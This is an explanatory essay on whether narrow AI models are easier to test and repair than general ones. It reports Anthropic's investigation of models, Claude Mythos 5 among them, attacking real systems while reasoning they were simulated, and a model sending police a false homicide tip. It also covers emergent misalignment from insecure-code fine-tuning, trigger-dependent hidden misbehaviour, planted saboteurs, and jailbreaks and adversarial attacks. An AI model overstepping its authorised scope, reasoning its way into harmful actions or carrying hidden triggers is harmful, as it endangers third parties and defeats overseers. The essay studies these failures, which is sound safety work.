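In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew the first explanation, concluding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. In the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers tested whether the model was simply unable to recognise the real internet. If so, it should have misread the evidence in any context. They showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps.

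The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. It gave up its original route only after a line of output explicitly identified the system as being on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

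A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The model's recent activity seemed to make it more likely to continue. Natural language autoencoders gave weaker evidence. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called the environment simulated, their descriptions of its activations suggested that the environment was real.

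Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless in pursuing its task and had shown what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing. The replays are good evidence for both conclusions because they compare the model's actions under different conditions rather than relying on its explanations. They are less conclusive about whether the model knew it was deceiving itself, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of this.

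Similar attacks by two other models had partly different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission. It went ahead much less often when given clues that the attack was unauthorised. An unreleased research model attacked other systems after its assigned target had shut down. When the researchers added an instruction letting it end an impossible task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay that started shortly after the shutdown. An engineer who treated all three cases as the same fault would probably have chosen a repair that suited only one of them.

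Anthropic is much less sure why training produced this behaviour, and did not identify a single root cause. It found milder biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of the reinforcement-learning episodes it examined, but the rate did not increase during training, which suggests that training did not directly reward it. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced it. For the related habit of trying to break out of test environments, Anthropic suspects that models had learned to cheat in flawed training tasks. In a simplified simulation of another attack, a model deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

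The repairs address several of these possible causes. Anthropic is removing training tasks that encourage cheating and adding alignment training, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers monitoring and containment. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly writing that the environment was a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. Even so, the fault is clearly less common in the newer models, though it still occurs.

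In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, which the company judged significantly less severe. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, and it sent a police department a made-up tip about a homicide. The fault was partly in the model's instructions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that they forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

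### What planted faults leave out

Researchers can calculate a success rate only when the fault was planted, because otherwise nobody knows the right answer. Planted faults are therefore the best way to compare tools, as in the trial of natural language autoencoders, but the success rates may not apply to real faults.

A planted fault usually has one cause that its makers can name, so a grader can check a report against it. No one has established such a cause for GPT-4o's flattery or Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Planted faults also tend to come from narrow training, which Minder and colleagues found leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Both differences make planted faults easier to find. Training a model to conceal its fault makes the fault harder to find, whereas many real faults are in plain view. GPT-4o's flattery was one of these, but nobody had written a test for it.

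In Anthropic's January 2026 trial, auditors caught every planted saboteur, but the company's audit of Mythos 5 before its release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the model showed in one exercise. The saboteurs had not learned to hide, so an auditor could expect to see signs of sabotage in many situations. The Mythos 5 exercise mixed signs of reality and simulation and had no permitted solution, a combination that Anthropic had never tested.

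Investigating more real faults is the obvious way to learn how well the tools work on them. Anthropic reports that its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models. The team also now prioritises finding root causes, partly because of attacks like those above, according to Lindsey, and this work should add to the evidence. No one will know the true causes in advance, so the team will have to judge an explanation by whether it predicts new failures and whether removing the supposed cause prevents them.

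## Whether a narrow task is easier to specify and test

The first argument that specialised models are easier to verify is that a model with one job encounters fewer kinds of situation. Its developers can often say what a correct output is and under what conditions people should use the model. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning partly because the model later encountered a combination of circumstances that nobody had tested.

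Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, give the example of automatic emergency braking in cars. The system has a simple sensor, such as radar, and a stated range of use, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph. If the system received three readings (the distance to the obstacle, the car's speed and the closing speed), each rounded to one of 1,000 levels, there would be a billion combinations. A computer that tried a million a second could test them all in under 17 minutes.

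A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive this many different prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens:

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Testing all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts at a million per second would take 10⁴⁹⁹⁴ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would remain to be tested.

This comparison exaggerates the effect of generality, because the number of possible inputs depends more on the kind of input than on the breadth of the task. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such photographs. A network that only decides whether a photograph of this size shows a cat has far more possible inputs than the chatbot. Properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks could be proved because the networks were small and had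 five inputs each, but many narrow tasks need larger networks with many more inputs.

The cat detector's main advantage is that people can label its photographs and collect a representative sample of real use, which is very hard to obtain for a chatbot.

### The case for specialised systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their case on ordinary engineering practice. Engineers divide a complex system into modules with clearly defined jobs, then test each module separately and sometimes prove it correct. One example is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Because it does nothing else, researchers could study it thoroughly for decades, and almost all complex software now relies on it. Engineers can also use a module's defined job to decide which permissions it needs. A model that sorts images doesn't need internet access, and withholding it limits the damage if the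 model is faulty.

They acknowledge a statistical counterargument known as Stein's paradox. For three or more separate quantities, a method that combines all the data can have a lower expected total error than estimating each quantity separately, whatever the true values are. Training only on the target task can therefore reduce accuracy. IBM's database-query model, for instance, did better when its training also included general text, mathematics and code.

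SHA-256 is also an unusually favourable example, because people wrote it line by line to an exact specification. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that learned systems are poorly suited to specification, and that translation, email drafting and content recommendation are extremely hard to specify. A narrow task can therefore lack an exact specification.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who study the assurance of safety-critical systems, put more weight on size. They accept that formal methods can verify networks with few inputs, but say these methods can't verify the large networks used for perception in cars, which also lack formal specifications. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they add that even systems with a specific function often have no adequate specification.

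They would therefore surround a learned component with simpler guards, which are easier to design when the system has a specific purpose. A self-driving car might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. Engineers can foresee that this classification might be wrong and add a separate system that changes lanes in case the object is solid. The developer of a language model doesn't know where customers will deploy it, so they can't list the hazards in the same way. The available guards cover only very general requirements, such as obeying the law.

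Bengio and colleagues also conclude that developers cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a general-purpose model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Such models have so many uses that it is very difficult to design tests for every failure. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training just by rewriting harmful requests in the past tense.

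Yoshua Bengio, who chaired that report, has also argued directly for specialised systems. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that most applications in business, science and medicine need a system specialised in one kind of question. He thinks stricter oversight of general-purpose systems would encourage developers to build more specialised ones.

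The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related argument in the New York Times, quoted in Goforth's *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*. Marcus wrote that AlphaFold and Waymo's driving systems will not deceive or blackmail people, as chatbots have done in experiments, because their operating parameters are much narrower. The argument is convincing for those failures, since a program that outputs the positions of atoms cannot make a threat, but it does not rule out others. AlphaFold can still predict the wrong structure, and a driving system can still hit a pedestrian.

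### What regulators ask for

Aviation and medical regulators already rely on a system's stated purpose. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Its approach requires developers to define an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system will work. EASA added in a 2026 paper that users and authorities need enough information to understand the system's intended function, limitations and assumptions. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning and generative AI later. Current language models are a form of generative AI, and their training includes reinforcement learning.

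Even narrow learned systems do not fit existing aviation software standards. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, explains that these standards are insufficient because they assume developers work from requirements, while developers of learned systems work from data.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) typically regulates a medical product according to its intended use, as DiAngelo (2024) explains in *What does the advent of generative AI mean for the FDA's legal framework?* A network that looks for pneumonia in X-rays has an obvious intended use. RAPS reports that an FDA official named open-ended inputs and outputs as an obstacle to defining the intended use of generative devices. According to MedTech Dive, the agency had authorised nearly 1,000 AI-enabled devices, none of them generative, when its advisers discussed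 the problem in November 2024. A later FDA paper describes generative products as giving "unbounded outputs" and stresses oversight throughout a device's life, including monitoring after release.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to letting a general practitioner operate on eyes more freely than an ophthalmologist. The stricter rules may exist partly because regulators know what a specialised medical model is for and can write rules for that use.

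### Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a good test of whether a precise task is enough to produce a reliable model. The rules determine every legal move and the winner. A full-size board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are fewer than 10¹⁷³ possible positions. The best programs play far better than any person.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, using that program's network to predict KataGo's moves. It leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. The same attacker loses to human amateurs.

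The developer of KataGo responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08% at first) from hand-made positions with such rings. The original attacker then stopped winning, but researchers trained new attackers. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The table gives the results of the main ring attacks and how many positions KataGo or its replacement searched per move. Searching about 64 positions per move is enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

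| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practised on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same version | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Practised on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practised on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
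| Transformer in place of the usual network | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and retrained KataGo to resist it. The final version lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against, but 42% to a new attacker trained with about a quarter as much computing as that version. The transformer was a test of whether the weakness arises because the usual convolutional network judges groups of stones too locally. The transformer also lost, so the convolutional design cannot be the only cause.

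The defences made attacks harder but did not correct the underlying mistake. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096. The new attacks varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning a general way to tell when a ring is in danger.

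Practising on rings also did not fix unrelated weaknesses. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when that version searched 512 positions per move. The attacker got it to give away two stones unnecessarily, then exploited the rule against repeating a position.

A tester who watched only ordinary games would probably have missed these failures, because such positions seldom arise. But the exact rules of Go made the search for failures much easier. The researchers could train an attacker automatically because a program can check who won, and nobody could dispute that KataGo had failed. An attacker searching for bad legal advice from a chatbot would first need a reliable way to recognise it.

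### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

In medical imaging, a narrow model can pass a fair test for the wrong reason. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two US hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other.

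They measured the chance that the network would give a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network. It was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third.

The difference in pneumonia rates had given the network a shortcut. Ranking patients by hospital system alone scored 0.861 on the first test, and a network could identify the hospital system from the image more than 99.9% of the time. When the researchers selected training images so that both systems had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well at the third hospital system as at the original two.

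The task was narrow and the answers could be checked, but the first test covered only the two hospital systems that supplied the training images. Giving the network's range of use as "chest X-rays" would have hidden the lack of testing on images from other hospital systems. It would have been accurate to say "chest X-rays from these two hospital systems", but much less useful to a doctor elsewhere.

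### Equal scores and different mechanisms

Even a developer who knows about a shortcut cannot tell from an ordinary test score whether a model uses it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a general form of this problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use.

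A network with two weights shows how this happens. Let A be 1 if an X-ray shows cloudy lungs and B be 1 if it carries a certain hospital's mark, and let both be 0 otherwise:

output = w₁A + w₂B

Suppose A and B are always equal in the training images, and the right output is 1 when both are 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give perfect answers. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, because A and B are always equal. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.1, training adds 0.4 to each and ends at 0.7 and 0.3. If they are −0.2 and 0.4, training ends at 0.2 and 0.8.

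Both networks correctly classify every test image from the same hospital. A patient at another hospital has cloudy lungs but no mark, so A is 1 and B is 0. The first network outputs 0.7 and the second 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first detects the disease, and the results differ only because of the random start.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Networks that differed only in their random seed scored nearly the same on the standard test, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

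General-purpose models have this problem too. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. An engineer checking the eye network can list the most likely changes, such as new cameras and new groups of patients, and test each one. A chatbot's work can vary in too many ways to list, and few testers would have expected tone to affect accuracy.

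### Hard questions right and easy ones wrong

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) showed that the language models of the time could solve hard problems and still fail easy ones, which examiners usually assume a student will not do. They tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, with questions graded by how difficult people would find them. Larger models and those with more training to follow instructions solved more of the hard questions, but no model had a level of difficulty below which users could rely on it completely. The newer models also declined fewer questions, and gave wrong answers to many that older models would have declined.

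The models that Zhou and colleagues studied date from 2023 or earlier, and the study's specific examples are out of date, but the unevenness persisted in later models. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled with some apparently simpler tasks, including counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. Models have improved considerably since then, so some of these weaknesses may also have gone.

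Uneven performance makes testing more work because success on hard questions is weak evidence of success on easier ones of a different kind. If a model does 20 kinds of task, a tester can run 3,000 tests on each, or 60,000 in total, but no tester has a complete list of the kinds of task a general-purpose model does. Specialised models can be uneven too, as KataGo's trouble with rings of stones shows, but their testers have much less to search.

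### Narrowing the use of a general-purpose model

Bengio told the Canadian committee that developers can turn a large language model into a specialised system whose knowledge covers only certain questions. Removing the rest of the model's knowledge is difficult in practice, and harder than restricting how people use it. Many of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap examined still contained the answers that unlearning was supposed to remove.

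Suppose a company uses a language model only to read invoices. Its software gives the model one invoice at a time, accepts only a list of amounts and a total, and checks that the amounts add up. The company can write a specification (the amounts must match the invoice) and test the model on a representative sample of its own invoices. It therefore gets most of the benefits of a narrow task, even though the model still has billions of weights and can do unrelated things such as write poetry.

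Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend aiming for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

Some of the drawbacks of generality remain. A dishonest supplier could print an instruction on an invoice telling the model to report different amounts, and a language model might follow it, whereas a network that only recognises digits could not. If the false amounts added up, the software's check would not catch them. The company would also need to test the model on invoices from new suppliers, because a model that has learned where its usual suppliers print the total could make the same kind of mistake as the X-ray network.

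## Whether training across many domains makes faults spread

The second argument for specialised models is that domains that share weights also share faults. Using a language model only to read invoices limits what users can ask, but the same weights were also trained on poetry, medicine and computer code. A failure may originate in a domain that nobody thought to examine, and a repair may do damage elsewhere, as when editing one fact changes the model's answers about related facts.

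A model with three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it has one score for how careful it is when it writes code and another for how careful it is when it gives advice. Each score is the sum of a shared weight, s, and a weight of its own:

care in code = s + c

care in advice = s + a

All three weights start at 0.5, so both scores are 1. Fine-tuning on careless code then pushes the code score to 0. Gradient descent lowers s and c equally, so both end at 0. This reduces the advice score to 0.5, although the training included no advice. If code and advice had separate networks, the advice score would have stayed at 1.

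Sharing can also help a repair. Training on careful code until the code score returns to 1 raises s and c by 0.5 each, which also returns the advice score to 1. Training on careful advice instead raises s and a by 0.25 each. The advice score is then 1 but the code score is only 0.25, so an engineer who tested only the advice would wrongly conclude that the fault was gone.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

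The strongest evidence that this happens in real models comes from an experiment in early 2025 by Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security weakness. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The model's answers then included a claim that AIs should rule the world and, for a user who had had enough of her husband, a suggestion to give him muffins containing antifreeze. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

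The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed none unless the researchers asked it for code.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original study. One had secure answers to the same requests. The other had the insecure answers, but the users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither caused broad misbehaviour on the standard questions, so training on code was not enough to cause it. An engineer investigating a complaint about an answer on muffins would have had no obvious reason to check the programming data.

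### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, made it misbehave on unrelated prompts, as did fine-tuning it on insecure code. Fine-tuning on correct answers did not. They had used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of the eight domains, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice listed ways to make money quickly, starting with robbing a bank.

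The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so the bad data did not cause it just by weakening that training. It also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues selected, from 2.1 million sparse autoencoder latents, the 1,000 whose activation had risen most after fine-tuning, and steered the model with each. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave. Subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models, almost eliminating it after training on insecure code but having less effect after training on bad legal advice.

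Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Strengthening a villain character is one way to make bad car advice more probable, but it also makes other harmful behaviour more probable, such as suggesting a bank robbery. If this is right, breadth of training matters, because a model trained only on code would have had little chance to learn the character. OpenAI's later attribution study, which traced two different failures to one "provocative" latent, is consistent with this explanation.

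### Where the fault spreads and how far

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the fine-tuned model takes on a generally evil character. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activation was from its average activation on the fine-tuning data. The further away a prompt was, the less the fine-tuned model misbehaved on it, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The pattern would probably be weaker for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

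When four models were simply instructed to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08. The paper presents this as evidence that fine-tuning does something different from switching on a persona. But the four correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one model, Olmo, the instruction produced as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did.

Their evidence about repairs is more convincing. They fine-tuned one copy of Olmo on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, and extracted a "misalignment direction" from each. Removing the medical model's direction from its activations lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%, so a repair designed for one fault made a similar-looking fault worse. This doesn't contradict the results on GPT-4o, since two faults can share a latent and still differ in other ways.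 But an engineer can't assume that the shared part is the whole fault.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that they could use activations from before fine-tuning to predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. Given this and the link with distance, an engineer who has found bad training data can test the prompts closest to it first instead of testing every domain equally.

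How far the fault spreads also depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside each dataset's domain:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If the rate of deception rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has moved halfway to 1, the worst possible. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306, and the far smaller Qwen3-8B scored 0.236.

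All eight models are general-purpose, so broad training alone does not determine how far a fault spreads. The two extreme scores, from Ministral and Qwen3.8, are less certain than they look. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have come from reduced ability. In Qwen3.8, the fine-tuning method could change the attention weights in only 16 of 64 layers, which may have limited the fault's spread. Each combination had only one training run.

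The usual test for emergent misalignment can also miss the spread. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on Betley's eight standard questions, although discrimination had shifted by 0.18. Harmless data can produce rates similar to those from malicious data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 5.9% of coherent replies after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study that used misaligned code. Either harmless data can cause the fault, or the test partly measures something else.

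### Repairs that spread too

But shared weights may also let one repair help in every domain. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it instead on a similar number of examples of correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, although the original fault was unrelated to health. As in the three-weight model, the unrelated repair was less complete, and the model that received it still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

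OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an even broader repair. Training on bad advice had weakened another latent, one normally active at the start of a chatbot's replies and associated with clear, practical explanations. Strengthening this "assistant persona" latent brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested, whatever data had misaligned it.

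One latent can also reveal faults from many domains. The toxic persona latent became clearly more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas tests of behaviour detected misalignment only when the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. If each domain had its own network, an engineer would have to find a different warning sign for each one.

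Later work suggests that the quick repairs may be less effective than they seemed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on good advice. The model seemed repaired after 40 good examples and appeared to resist further bad training, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared, and bad data could misalign the repaired model again. They tested only one model, and nobody has shown that answer length explains the OpenAI results, though this would be easy to check.

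Dubiński and colleagues found that good data can hide the fault. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when an added instruction told it to format its answer as a Python string, as in a programming task. Training on good data after the bad data worked better. After 10,000 good examples, the rate with the Python instruction was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

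In another of their experiments, 20% of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An engineer who repairs a fault with data from another domain should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble the original bad data.

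### Questioning the model

Another advantage of a general language model is that an engineer can question it about itself, which is impossible with a network that only sorts X-rays. Betley's team discovered emergent misalignment partly in this way. They asked the fine-tuned model to rate the security of its code out of 100, and its output was 15. When they asked it to rate its own alignment, the output was 40, which persuaded them to investigate further.

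A general model's answers about itself are only clues to a fault. Claude Mythos 5's written account of its own beliefs, for example, misled Anthropic's first investigation. Still, a general model can follow a new instruction, explain a proposed repair, or write tests for a copy of itself. Natural language autoencoders depend on the same breadth of ability, because they adapt a copy of the model to describe the model's activations.

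Engineers can get some of this help with a specialised model, even one that doesn't understand English, by using a language model to describe its features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agents wrote biological descriptions of all 16,384 latents found in one layer of a protein model with 6 billion parameters.

### Inside weather and protein models

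Specialised networks can also be hard to read, which suggests that generality isn't the main cause of the difficulty. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, has 36.7 million parameters and is trained only to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) looked for the part of GraphCast that detects tropical cyclones. They scored each candidate on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a detector misses cyclones or raises false alarms. The best single neuron scored 0.01, hardly better than guessing, while the best sparse autoencoder latent scored 0.48. Strengthening or weakening that latent made the predicted storms stronger or weaker in physically consistent ways.

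Even so, the model represents a storm in more than one place. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast. The particular latents differed between autoencoders, but in each, several tracked a cyclone's position, intensity and pressure pattern, and some tracked both position and pressure. An engineer investigating a misplaced hurricane would have the same trouble finding a single cause as one investigating a chatbot's false statement.

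The results for proteins are similar. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. At most 46 of the 320 neurons in a layer (14%) clearly matched a known biological concept, compared with up to 2,548 of the 10,420 latents (24%). Part of the gap in counts comes from there being more latents than neurons, but the latents also covered far more concepts, 143 compared with 15.

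These results concern a different part of the network from Cammarata's view that neurons are readable, so they don't count against it. In both studies, a "neuron" is one number in the list that passes from layer to layer, like the residual stream of a language model. Cammarata's claims are about the neurons inside the layers. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not in those neurons, and so would have predicted both findings.

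Specialised models make it easier to check what a part means. MacMillan and Ouellette could compare a latent with maps of past cyclones, and Simon and Zou could use Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins with labelled features. Simon and Zou also mention earlier work on chess and Othello, where researchers compared latents with known board positions. Nobody has a comparable record of when a chatbot was being honest. The protein database has gaps, though, and its concepts matched less than 20% of the latents.

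Both teams also ran the control that Méloux and colleagues recommend. In ESM-2 with shuffled weights, no latents matched the biological concepts, although hundreds matched single amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In an untrained GraphCast, the latents mostly marked particular regions of the globe. The better descriptions therefore reflect something the models learned in training.

### Driving systems with and without modules

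A self-driving car has a fairly narrow purpose, but its developers can still choose how much of a network its tasks share. In a modular design, one network detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a planning program chooses a path. In an end-to-end design, a single network turns camera images into steering. Nvidia's network was of this kind, and it steered towards the guardrail when given a darker image.

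Suppose a self-driving car with modular software brakes on an empty road. An engineer can look at the software's list of detected objects. If the list contains a pedestrian who was not there, the fault is probably in the detector, which the engineer can retrain and test separately. An end-to-end network may not produce such a list. Its developers can train it to output one as well, but they then have to check that the steering depends on the list.

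Modules limit the spread of faults but don't stop it. If a detector places pedestrians half a metre too far away, engineers may tune the planner to stop half a metre earlier. Correcting the detector would then make the car stop too soon. The list of objects that a detector passes to the planner also leaves out details that might matter, such as which way a pedestrian is looking, and a network trained end to end can learn to use them. The choice is therefore partly between a modular system that is easier to debug and an end-to-end system that may fail less often.

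### Separating breadth from size, data and effort

The results on specialised and general models are hard to compare because the models differ in more than the breadth of their training. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 200 times as many parameters as GraphCast and about 1,000 times as many as the smallest ESM-2. The tasks also differ in difficulty. A cyclone has a position and a wind speed, but whether an answer is misleading may depend on what the user already knows. Research effort is unequal too, because most of these tools came from work on language models and scientists later adapted them to weather and proteins. A tool that works badly on GraphCast may only need more adaptation.

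Size is the easiest of these to isolate. Cammarata trained versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. This suggests that individual neurons do not become harder to understand as a network grows, although there are more of them to read. However, Cammarata largely relied on personal judgement to decide what counted as readable, and the experiment varied the network's size, not the breadth of its training.

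To test the effect of breadth fairly, researchers could train two models with the same architecture, one on code alone and the other on code, medicine, law and fiction. They would then plant the same fault in both and measure how long investigators took to find it, how far it spread, and what else a repair changed. If the total amount of training data were equal, the general model would get less code and might be worse at it. If the amount of code were equal, the general model would train for longer. The researchers would therefore need to run both versions of the test, with several random seeds for each.

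IBM's experiment with database queries came close to this design, and the broader training data gave the better result. But the base model had already learned from many domains, and IBM measured how often the queries were right, not how hard it was to diagnose the wrong ones.
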